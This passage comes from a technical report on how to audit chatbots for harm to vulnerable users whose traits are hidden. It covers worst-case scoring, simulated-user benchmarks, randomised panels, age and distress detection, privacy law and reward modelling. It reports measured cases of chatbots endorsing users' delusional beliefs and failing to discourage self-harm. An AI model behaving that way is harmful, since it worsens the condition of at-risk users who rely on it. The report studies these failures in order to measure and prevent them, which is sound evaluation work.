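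A low score also doesn't show that the chatbot should have replied differently, because some people's circumstances are so difficult that any short answer is risky. The second study gives some evidence that better replies existed, since the chatbots' advice scored higher when they were given more information, but nobody rated those replies for users with other profiles. A worst-case rule compares replies, so an auditor who wants to apply one should collect at least two replies to each question and have the judge rate both for every profile.

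### Audits of newer chatbots

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each on the same 200 simulated patients. Some patients were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and 40 were at no risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score (98.96 out of 100) and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk (96.11).

The averages obscure a weakness in exploring risk, which includes asking the user about it. Scores for this averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93, while those for clinical judgement averaged 99.8.

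A GPT-4o judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's opinion. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because nearly every chatbot scores close to 100 on clinical judgement, so a judge that approved of everything would rarely be wrong there. Agreement was 77.5% on how serious a suicide risk was, which is harder to judge.

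*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays real conversations instead of simulating users. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots donated their transcripts. Moore and colleagues gave newer models excerpts of up to 20 messages and had them reply in place of the original chatbot. In excerpts chosen to test for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, GPT-5.4 behaved this way in 15.6% of replies and Grok 4.20 without reasoning in about 70%. Some results were worse with more context, and failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were included. The method cannot show how a user would have responded to the new replies, because the users in the transcripts were responding to the original chatbot.

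Two other audits examined long conversations. *SimAI* (2026) simulated 42 vulnerable users and found that risk was lowest with Claude Opus 4.5, higher with Gemini 3 Pro and highest with GPT-4o. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 days of messages from a user with emerging psychosis. The models' behavior followed four patterns over time, each potentially harmful in a different way.

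### Reporting the worst profile as well as the average

For a given chatbot, let $\hat r(s)$ be the average risk score over its conversations with profile $s$. An audit in the spirit of the infimum-optimal rule would report two numbers:

$$\sum_s p_s\,\hat r(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_s \hat r(s),$$

where $p_s$ is the weight given to each profile. The worst case is a maximum here because higher scores mean more risk. For a score where higher is better, it is the minimum.

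Suppose one chatbot scores 3 with all 30 profiles, and another scores 2 with 28 of them and 8 with the other two. The second has the better average, 2.4, so a buyer who sees only the average would choose it despite its worst score of 8.

The average depends on how the profiles are weighted, and the weights are usually arbitrary. SIM-VAIL weights its 30 profiles equally, and 12 of them describe users with psychosis or mania, so these users get 40% of the weight. OpenAI, by comparison, found possible signs of these conditions in 0.07% of weekly users. The maximum needs no weights, but it depends on which profiles are included, and adding a profile can never improve it. Worst scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if both audits used the same profiles.

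As with the minimum over small cells, chance makes the worst profile look worse than it is. If all 30 profiles are equally safe, with a true score of $r$, and each average comes from $n$ conversations whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

$$E\big[\max_s \hat r(s)\big] \approx r + 2.04\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

The highest of 30 normally distributed errors averages about two standard errors above zero. With three conversations per profile and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between conversations, the standard error is 0.87, so the worst-scoring profile will look about 1.8 points riskier than the others on average, even if all 30 have the same true risk. A chatbot whose replies vary a lot will also look worse than a consistent one with the same true risk. Running more conversations per profile reduces both problems.

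The profiles in SIM-VAIL do differ, since random variation between repeated conversations accounts for only about a tenth of the differences among its three-conversation averages. But if the overall average is around 4.3, we should expect a profile-chatbot pair that scored 9 to score about 8.5 when tested again.

The remedy, as in Semenova's method, is to pick the worst profile from one set of conversations and measure it on another. If $\hat s$ is the profile that looked worst in the first round, and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the scores from the two rounds, then

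$$E\big[\hat r_2(\hat s)\big] \;\le\; \max_s r(s) \;\le\; E\big[\max_s \hat r_1(s)\big].$$

On average, the first round overstates the worst case, and the retest understates it because the auditor may have picked the wrong profile. The auditor is less likely to miss the true worst profile if they retest the five worst-looking ones instead of only one. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 35 new conversations will measure a profile's average score to within half a point.

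Those conversations should also use new descriptions of the same kind of user. SIM-VAIL has one description per profile, so its repetitions measure how much the score varies for that description, but not how much it would vary among depressed users who want reassurance.

Moore and colleagues show why retesting matters. They chose excerpts in which the original chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had behaved badly. In the excerpts for delusional behaviour, 86.2% of the original replies showed it. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, 50.3% of its replies did. Some of the original replies came from other models, but much of the fall would be expected from selecting bad replies. A newer chatbot that scored 50% on these messages would therefore be no improvement on GPT-4o.

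### Groups too rare to meet by chance

An auditor who samples real users at random may miss the group that the system harms. If that group makes up a share $p$ of users, the chance that a random sample of $n$ users contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Reducing this chance to 5% takes a sample of roughly $3/p$ users.

| Group's share of users | Users needed for a 95% chance of including one | Users needed to include 170 on average |
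|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 170,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1.7 million |

The last column uses the earlier estimate that an auditor needs about 170 ill users to measure an effect on them to within 3 points. Sampling one member of the group is rarely enough to detect harm. If a reply harms a tenth of a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 users, an auditor needs to sample about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of including someone it harms.

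Simulation removes this problem, since a rare profile takes no more work to test than a common one. But the auditor has to think of the profile first, while a large enough random sample includes kinds of people nobody thought to list.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) builds 30 simulated users from 40 published accounts of delusions involving chatbots, including news stories, court filings and clinical case reports. The profiles are therefore based on real events, but they leave out cases that were never published. Vowels and colleagues instead vary 122 features of their simulated patients, including grief, earlier risk and willingness to disclose. This can produce combinations that no published case describes.

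### From a judge's score to a person's health

A judge's score is an opinion about a text, and a simulated user's outcome is another text, such as the model's answer when asked how the user feels after the conversation. The $Y$ that a worst-case rule is supposed to protect is a real person's outcome. SIM-VAIL and both *Safe for Whom?* studies report only judges' scores, and there are reasons to doubt that any of these three quantities can substitute for another.

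Simulated users can change identity during an experiment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of two health-coaching chatbots tested on the same simulated 30-year-old man. One uses technical language, so the language model playing the man may continue as if he were a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, so the model may play him as someone less active. If he is happier with the second coach, it may be because he has become someone who is easier to please.

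The attributes the auditor left unspecified take different values depending on the chatbot, so the auditor compares the two chatbots on different people. The same confounding caused the naive rule to give the wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues detected the problem by asking simulated users about things a chatbot cannot have changed, such as their race or political party. The answers often differed between versions of a conversation. Specifying more attributes usually reduced these differences, but only if the attributes were relevant to the outcome. Adding general facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the differences larger. An auditor who studies diet advice should therefore specify the user's eating history before their postcode.

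Simulated users are also too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators gave more information up front, complained less when things went wrong, and often rated the chatbot more favourably. This error is serious when an attribute is hidden, because a simulated user who volunteers too much gives the chatbot an easier test than a more reticent real user would.

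Ratings of realism are limited evidence that simulated users resemble real ones. The doctors in SIM-VAIL's study rated 80% of the simulated messages as plausible or genuine, but *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on another mental-health audit, points out that clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy. People are usually more direct with a chatbot. Vowels and colleagues found substantial overlap between their simulated patients' conversations and those of real users, but none of the real users were at risk.

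The best evidence about real outcomes comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what care was needed. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home.

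| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients consulting the chatbots | 60.7% |
| People consulting the chatbots | under 34.5% |

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds or more of their conversations with people, so a judge reading the replies would have rated them fairly well. But people often left out important symptoms, and often did not pick the right one of the chatbot's suggestions. People without a chatbot named relevant conditions more often than people with one. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to people's success, so the simulations did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. The percentages may not apply to current chatbots, because the models date from 2024 and the participants were not actually ill, but they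 do show that the quality of a reply can differ greatly from its result.

Simulated audits are still useful for finding failures. If a chatbot agrees with a simulated user with psychosis that the neighbours are sending signals, the developer has reason to fix it without waiting to see whom it hurts. But when two defensible replies are each better for a different group, applying a worst-case rule also requires estimates of how much each group gains or loses.

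### A panel with measured attributes and outcomes

RISE needs $X$, $S$, $A$ and $Y$ for the same people. A developer could obtain them by recruiting a panel of users for a randomised comparison, though nobody appears to have done this for a chatbot using a worst-case rule.

Researchers would first measure the attributes with questionnaires and, where participants allow it, medical records. They would withhold this information from the chatbot, so that $S$ stays as hidden as it is in normal use. They would then assign each participant a version by coin toss, which satisfies positivity and unconfoundedness by design. They would store the conversations, and months later researchers who don't know which version each participant got would measure health, debts or whatever else the advice might affect.

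The timing of the coin toss determines what can be learned from the panel. If each participant gets one version for a month, their messages after the first day depend partly on that version, so $X$ can include only what was visible at the start. The data then show which version suits which participants, but not which reply suits a given question. To learn a rule for weight-loss questions, the developer should give everyone the same chatbot until their first such question and toss the coin then, so that $X$ can include everything up to that point.

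Kirk and colleagues showed that much of this is feasible. Their two trials enrolled a total of 3,534 people, and 89% of those in the four-week trial completed it. The researchers obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. The ChatGPT trial with nine versions, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), collected more than 300,000 messages as well as questionnaire responses.

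Measuring 170 people in each of 30 groups would require 5,100 participants at the end of the study, which means recruiting about 5,700 if 89% stay. A longer study could require far more. *Living with AI Companions* reached only 37.1% of its original participants after about a year, and at that rate the auditor would have to recruit nearly 14,000. Most recruits would have to come from targeted screening, because a random sample would contain too few people from rare groups.

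Dropping out can also bias the results, even when participants are assigned to versions at random. Suppose under one version 30% of ill participants relapse and score 0, while the rest score 20, for an average of 14. If everyone who relapses stops answering, the recorded average is 20. *Living with AI Companions* uses a statistical correction that models who returns, but this relies on assumptions about the people who left. Medical records help more, because they can show a relapse even if the participant stops answering questionnaires.

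People in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to volunteer for a study of it, so the sample is skewed before anyone drops out. Researchers can give more weight to volunteers who resemble underrepresented users, but they can judge resemblance only by characteristics they observe. Participants may also write differently when they know someone will read their messages.

The panel would hold unusually sensitive data, because it links intimate conversations to diagnoses. Removing names isn't enough to protect its members. Moore and colleagues used software to remove identifying details from their transcripts, and then eight researchers checked the excerpts by hand. They could not do this reliably for longer conversations and did not release them, even though some harmful behaviour was more common in them. In a panel of 5,000 people, a group of 1 in 1,000 has about five members, and publishing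 their average outcome could expose them. A privacy rule against reporting on small groups can therefore prevent an auditor from reporting the outcome of the worst-off group.

Ethics limits which replies a panel can compare. Researchers may not give people with eating disorders advice they believe will harm them. They can compare two replies when experts disagree about which is better, or compare the current chatbot with a more cautious version, so that nobody gets a more permissive answer than usual. Anyone in immediate danger has to get help whichever version they use, so the study will underestimate the worst outcomes. For replies that no ethics committee would allow, the cell for the vulnerable group stays empty and RISE cannot estimate it, so auditors can rely only on simulation and clinical judgement.

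### Asking users what harmed them

In all of these methods, researchers decide what counts as harm and which attributes matter. Cha argues for giving users more say. Users could mark a reply as harmful when they receive it and explain why if they wish. They could also see descriptions of harm from people with similar experiences, and adopt or reject them. Cha reasons that personalised chatbots behave differently with each person, so a test with no memory of earlier conversations may miss problems that occur in real ones.

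*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. More than half assessed the model, 43% assessed its output, and only a quarter assessed how users interact with it, with some measures assessing more than one of these. Many had no clear link to the point at which people experience harm.

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer participants examined four kinds of AI system. The group that discussed therapy chatbots for queer youth worried that a chatbot trained on transcripts could reproduce the prejudices that had driven people away from therapists. It also noted that a flawed chatbot may still be worth having for someone who cannot safely see a therapist. Another group considered chatbots funded by advertising, which might show ads for conversion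 therapy to a user who mentions their sexuality. None of SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles would reveal that harm.

The workshop shows that such audits can suggest harms to look for. It does not show that they find more than other methods, because Pranav and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary audit. The participants all had technical backgrounds in AI and spent only 30 minutes on the analysis, and the shared worksheet may have led them to similar answers.

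Reporting harm also takes work. Cha points out that people who are already well served by a chatbot's defaults have little to correct, while people from minorities may have to object repeatedly and disclose more about themselves each time. Reporting therefore has to be voluntary, and a user's safety should not depend on it.

User reports cannot replace measured outcomes either. Cha's proposal concerns harms that people recognise and feel bad about. Someone who experiences food restriction as progress may be grateful for advice that makes them worse, and so would have nothing to report. Like lawsuits, reports also leave out similar users who were fine. Auditors can best use reports earlier, when deciding which profiles to simulate and what to ask a panel about.

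## When is it better to find out the attribute than to guard against every value?

If a developer can measure hidden attributes for a panel of volunteers, it could also try to learn them for every user and give each one the reply that suits them. In the running table, the best rule that uses $S$ would average 21.25 points per person, which is 5.75 more than the mean-optimal rule (15.5) and 8.25 more than the infimum-optimal rule (13). On the infimum objective, which averages the lowest cell at each $X$, knowing $S$ raises the score by only 2 points, from 12 to 14.

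Knowing who is ill improves the average outcome by an amount that depends on how common the illness is and on what the developer would otherwise do. These are the gains for $X \le 0.5$.

| Rule the developer would otherwise use | Half of users ill | 1% of users ill |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-optimal (direct answer for everyone) | 6.5 | 0.13 |
| Infimum-optimal (cautious answer for everyone) | 9.5 | 18.8 |

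Finding out the attribute is worth most to a developer who would otherwise guard against every value to protect a small group. If few users are ill, a developer who gives everyone the cautious answer restricts nearly everybody, and finding out who is ill would let the healthy have the direct answer. A developer who already gives everyone the direct answer gains less, because finding out would only spare the few who are ill, which hardly changes the average outcome.

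### How accurate a guess has to be

Suppose the developer can guess who is ill, and the guess is right with probability $q$ for ill and healthy users alike. Those it takes to be healthy get the direct answer and the others get the cautious one. For $X \le 0.5$, the two groups then average

$$\text{healthy: } 30q + 11(1-q) = 11 + 19q, \qquad \text{ill: } 13q.$$

If half of these users are ill, the overall average is $5.5 + 16q$, which beats the mean-optimal rule's 15 once $q$ exceeds 59.4%. The ill are always the worse-off group. Their average passes 11, the lowest outcome under the infimum-optimal rule, only when $q$ exceeds $11/13$, or 84.6%. (Under that rule it is the healthy who get 11. The ill get 13, so no guess can make them better off than blanket caution does.)

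| Share of users who are ill | Accuracy needed to beat the mean-optimal rule on average | Accuracy needed to beat the infimum-optimal rule for the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.4% | 84.6% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 84.6% |

The first threshold rises when the illness is rare because there are many more healthy users to misjudge. If 1% of users are ill, a guess that is 95% accurate lowers the overall average by 0.8 points, though it raises the average for ill users from 0 to 12.35.

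False alarms do not affect the second threshold, so a detector can easily pass it without being able to tell ill users from healthy ones. If a detector flagged nine users in ten at random, the ill would average 11.7 and the healthy 12.9, both above 11. This is equivalent to the lottery discussed earlier. An improvement for the worse-off group is therefore weak evidence that a detector can identify who is ill.

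A strict infimum-optimal rule would ignore an imperfect guess. Even when $X$ includes the guess, a few of the people guessed to be healthy are ill, and the direct answer still gives them 0, so the rule selects the cautious answer. The 84.6% threshold is for a developer who protects the ill as a group and accepts that ill people wrongly guessed to be healthy will get 0. A less strict rule, quantile-optimal at $\tau = 0.25$, uses the guess when fewer than a quarter of the people guessed to be healthy are ill, which requires an accuracy of 75% if the groups are equal in size.

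The guess also has to use information beyond $X$. In the table, the two values of $S$ are equally likely at every value of $X$, so no program could guess $S$ from $X$ alone with better than 50% accuracy. A developer who wants a better guess has to look at more of the user's history, buy a measurement, or ask the user.

### Which missing variables are worth collecting

The work on runtime confounding described earlier covers single decisions. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) extends it to sequences of decisions in which each action affects what happens next, as in a conversation.

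Their method estimates how a new rule would have performed by reweighting past cases. Let $H_k$ be the full record up to step $k$, hidden variables included, and $H_k^X$ the part of it that the new rule will be able to see. By step $t$, a past case has the weight

$$\rho_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(A_k \mid H_k^X)}{\pi_b(A_k \mid H_k)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new rule's probability of taking the recorded action and $\pi_b$ is the past decision-makers' probability of taking it. The numerator uses only the visible history, because the new rule has nothing else to go on. The denominator uses the full record, because the past decision-makers acted on it.

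The advisers gave the direct answer to nine in ten healthy users and one in ten ill ones. To estimate what would happen if everyone got it, an analyst can weight each healthy recipient by $1/0.9$ and each ill one by $1/0.1$, which gives the correct weighted average of 15. An analyst who also left illness out of the denominator would weight every recipient by $1/0.5$ and get the naive answer of 27.

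The weights multiply across steps, so an ill user who got the direct answer five times in a row would count 100,000 times. In experiments that mostly have five steps, Kim and colleagues limit the weights by considering only rules fairly close to past practice. They also combine the weights with a model of later outcomes, much as Coston and colleagues do for a single decision.

The method needs the same assumptions as a single decision (consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness), but they must hold at every step. The logs must also record the hidden variables, and chatbot developers' logs do not.

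With $J$ for the average total reward, the loss that remains however much data there is equals

$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_X^*),$$

the difference between the best rule that sees everything and the best rule that sees only $X$. In the running table it is the 5.75 points from before. To test whether it is zero, Kim and colleagues learn one rule of each kind on half the data and compare their results on the other half. The test is shakiest when the true answer is zero. If the hidden variables never change the best action, the two learned rules may coincide, the difference between them has no variation, and the formula breaks down. Kim and colleagues rule this case out by assumption.

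For a single decision, a gap of exactly zero would mean that even someone who cares about the worst case doesn't need to find out the attribute. At every $X$, one action would be at least as good as the other for every hidden value, so it would be a best choice under both the mean and the infimum. A small gap gives much less assurance, because a few users may still lose a lot. When 1% of the users with $X \le 0.5$ are ill, the gap there is 0.13 points, although each ill user loses 13.

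Kim and colleagues then ask which hidden variables are worth paying for. For each set of variables within the budget, their procedure learns the best rule that uses the set, then subtracts the set's cost from the rule's gain. It picks the set with the highest net gain on one part of the data, and recommends buying it only if the net gain is still positive on the other part. A more careful version requires the whole confidence interval for the net gain to lie above zero.

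They tested this on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, withholding a cognitive test score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype. Knowing the subtype raised the value of the learned rule by 6.05 points, while knowing any of the others raised it by almost nothing. Correcting for confounding made little difference here, because the rules needed the subtype itself and no analysis of the visible variables could supply it. But the careful version of the procedure acquired the subtype in only 58.7% of runs, even when it was free, and in most of the other runs it acquired nothing. So when the procedure recommends against collecting a variable, the reason may only be that there was too little data.

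The whole procedure maximises the average score, so if 1% of users are ill and obtaining a diagnosis lowers the score by more than 0.13 points per user, a developer who follows it will not find out who is ill. That is the wrong choice for anyone who wanted a worst-case rule. The developer could instead compare sets of variables by their worst-case scores, but Kim and colleagues do not work out the theory for that.

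### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI already predicts one hidden attribute, whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the prediction uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their usage changes over time, and the age they gave. The help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get a version that reduces graphic violence, sexual role-play and promotion of unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the current version, which is also meant for anyone who states an age between 13 and 17. OpenAI relies on the prediction when it is confident about someone's age and otherwise applies a worst-case rule, defaulting to the safer version.

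An adult placed in the teen version can get out by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults resent having to hand over more personal details because the system got their age wrong. The opposite error is harder to correct, because a 15-year-old classified as an adult isn't asked to verify anything and may not want the error fixed.

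OpenAI's descriptions of the system don't say how often it classes minors as adults or adults as minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, puts the share of minors classed as adults at roughly 12% "at times". About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that would be 12 million people. There seems to be no comparable figure for adults. ChatGPT has around a billion adult users, so each percentage point of error would put about 10 million of them in the teen version.

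Outside testing suggests that the system can miss even strong evidence. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers spent many days using accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The Institute's summary does not give the number of accounts, so an error rate can't be calculated from the result. The testers' hours and habits may also have been typical of adults. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates.

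In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played three general-purpose models recordings of American children aged about 5 to 11 and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly said yes in 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers they gave, depending on the model and the recording. From written transcripts alone, two of the models judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. The study did not test any company's own age-prediction system.

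A child who can retry an age check is more likely to pass, because a single mistake is enough. In the tests with background noise, only 6.1% of one model's answers were wrong, but it was tested on each child 27 times, and it classified 68% of the children as over 13 at least once.

The models also refused to answer many questions, so a product needs a rule for treating people the model does not place. For one model on six-second clips, the error rate was 42.5% among the questions it answered. Counting refusals, the rate falls to 14.7% if the product treats everyone it cannot place as a child, and rises to 80.1% if it treats them as adults. Another model refused every such question about one set of recordings, so its error rate was 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Because Stewart and colleagues tested only children, the 0% is not evidence of accuracy. A product that called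 everyone a child would also score 0% on this test, but it would misclassify every adult.

One finding matters to anyone who relies on a published accuracy figure. A software library had garbled the recordings before they reached one model, but nothing in the model's output showed this. It still answered confidently, and estimated the age of children averaging 7.4 years as 36.8.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring age from textual clues that build up over a conversation, such as mentions of school timetables or work shifts. The method scored about 6 to 8 percentage points higher on two standard measures than simply asking the same kind of model. When the evidence is insufficient, it records "not a minor", the reverse of OpenAI's default, although the paper notes that a deployed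 system could use a more conservative policy. The dialogues were synthetic and in Chinese, and half the speakers in the test were minors. If only one user in ten were a minor, a much larger share of the people it flags would be adults.

In face-based age checks known as Challenge 25, anyone who looks younger than 25 must show proof of age. This keeps out most minors but inconveniences many people aged 18 to 24. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers tests by the US standards agency, in which the best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7% for this use.

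### Detecting distress

Far fewer users show signs of a crisis than are young, so even an accurate detector of crises can be wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it does not publish the rates. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the 0.15% of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million weekly users, it would flag 1,350 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

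Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and shows a banner with helplines. A novelist who sees the banner loses very little, although the banner does not make a harmful answer harmless. In the running table, a healthy user who is wrongly flagged loses 19 points because the flag changes the answer. The thresholds above apply only to actions that do substantial harm when the guess is wrong. A developer who can find an action that does little harm in that case needs a much less accurate guess.

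Messaging a user's family is one of the more drastic precautions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone for the company to alert if they seem to be in serious danger of harming themselves. Trained staff review each case an automated system flags, and the alert leaves out what the user wrote. This review removes false alarms but cannot catch cases the automated system missed.

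The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the equivalent alerts for parents missed cases. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. If the system does wait for a history to build up, it will spare parents false alarms but miss teenagers who mention these problems only once.

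OpenAI also keeps short notes on serious safety concerns from earlier chats for a limited time and uses them in later ones. This adds to $X$ without requiring anything more from the user. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so the notes appear to make replies little worse, if at all, for people who are not in danger.

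### Asking the user

A clarifying question is an action whose main effect is to change $X$. Suppose the chatbot asks people who want to lose weight whether they have ever had an eating disorder. The question costs every user $k$ points in delay and irritation. A fraction $t$ of ill users say yes and get the cautious answer, and everyone else says no and gets the direct one. If $p$ is the share who are ill, then compared with giving everyone the direct answer, the average changes by

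$$13\,p\,t - k.$$

When half the users are ill and half of those admit it, asking is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 3.25 points. When 1% are ill, the burden has to be less than 0.065 points. The chatbot should therefore ask someone planning a three-day fast, but not someone who wants an idea for lunch. Kim and colleagues' procedure collects a variable for everyone or for no one, whereas a chatbot can decide when to ask. Their framework could still help, because a question is one more action in a sequence. The value of asking could be estimated from logs in which human advisers sometimes asked and sometimes did not.

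More than 85% of ill users would have to disclose their disorder for the worse-off group to end up above 11, even if asking had no downside. That is unlikely, because many hide the disorder or do not recognise it, and asking again would mostly get the same answer. It may work better to ask about less sensitive facts that bear on the same risk, such as height, weight and what the person ate yesterday, though people can misreport those too.

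There is little evidence on how well chatbots ask users for relevant facts about themselves. *Safe for Whom?* found that adding five facts about a user to the question narrowed the safety gap but did not close it. The researchers supplied those facts, so the chatbots did not have to ask for them. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, responded appropriately in 86% of these conversations, but the score covers several behaviours and does not show how good the questions were.

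### The privacy objection

Someone who asks about dieting without mentioning an eating disorder may have decided to keep it private. A developer who infers it anyway overrides that decision and then holds a record of the illness that could leak or be used in court or by advertisers. Inference also affects people who have nothing to hide. Zhang and colleagues use a separate step to decide whether to estimate age, because a mention of school does not justify profiling the speaker. When a guess is wrong, the person may have to reveal more to correct it, as adults do when they send Persona a selfie to prove their age.

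One reply is that a chatbot already acts on a guess about illness when it answers more carefully after noticing forum jargon, even if nobody records the guess. That is true, but it is a much better reason to use a clue within a conversation than to store a label. A stronger reply is that RISE uses $S$ only in training, so the developer needs to measure it only in a panel of people who consent, not in everyone. This may be the best practical argument for a worst-case rule over a prediction.

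Keeping illness private in this way leads to worse advice for some users, and the choice of rule determines whether those users are the ill or the healthy. Users who would willingly disclose an illness to get better advice should at least be able to.

### What the law allows and requires

European data-protection law restricts the use of some of the usual example attributes more than others. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation are special categories, which an organisation may process only under a listed exception such as explicit consent. Age and debt are ordinary personal data, but the organisation still needs a legal basis to process them and must collect no more than its purpose requires. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can count as sensitive too, so a stored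 guess that a user has an eating disorder probably needs an exception just as a diagnosis does. An organisation can meet these rules much more easily by using a panel whose members give explicit consent than by predicting every user's attributes.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They may not share it with other parties, which makes it hard to use an outside auditor who needs the data. A general chatbot giving diet advice is not normally high-risk under the Act, so the permission as adopted in 2024 does not help its developer. In November 2025 the European Commission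 proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would extend the permission to other AI systems and models. How much this would help a chatbot developer depends on the final wording and when it applies.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a provision that matches the division of labour in RISE. It allows organisations to process some sensitive data, including health data, to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups, but not to make decisions about a particular person.

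Several laws, however, encourage services to find out a user's age. Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks where a service must keep children away from certain content. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, as Stewart and colleagues summarise it, requires a business either to estimate its users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. These options correspond to predicting $S$ and guarding against its worst value. A federal court blocked the act in 2023 and again in 2025. None of the laws that Stewart and colleagues review specifies how many errors are acceptable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but explicitly does not require them to process additional personal data to determine whether a user is a minor.

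The same act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines for studies of systemic risks. The right covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Chatbots do not fit the act's definition of a platform well, because a platform must spread its users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not do that. A chatbot that searches the web more plausibly counts as a search engine. Even then, a company can ask to change a data request if it does not have the data. Researchers could obtain messages and replies this way, but they would still have to ask the users whether they were ill.

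## Can a chatbot be trained to protect users whose attributes are hidden?

A developer who neither records nor predicts users' attributes can protect vulnerable users only through the way the chatbot answers everyone. Much of that behaviour comes from people's comparisons of its replies. Annotators or users see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

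$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}},$$

where $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the two scores. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly, usually while keeping it close to the original model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

A reward model gives each reply a single score, as if everyone wanted the same thing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when people's choices depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects their feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can include an annotator's income, illness or mood, as well as the instructions the annotator was following.

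### Training as a vote

With unlimited data, the reward model ranks replies by a voting rule known as the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The reason is that the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted share of wins match its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the replies that win more often get the higher scores. (In practice a small penalty on large scores disturbs the match but not the order.)

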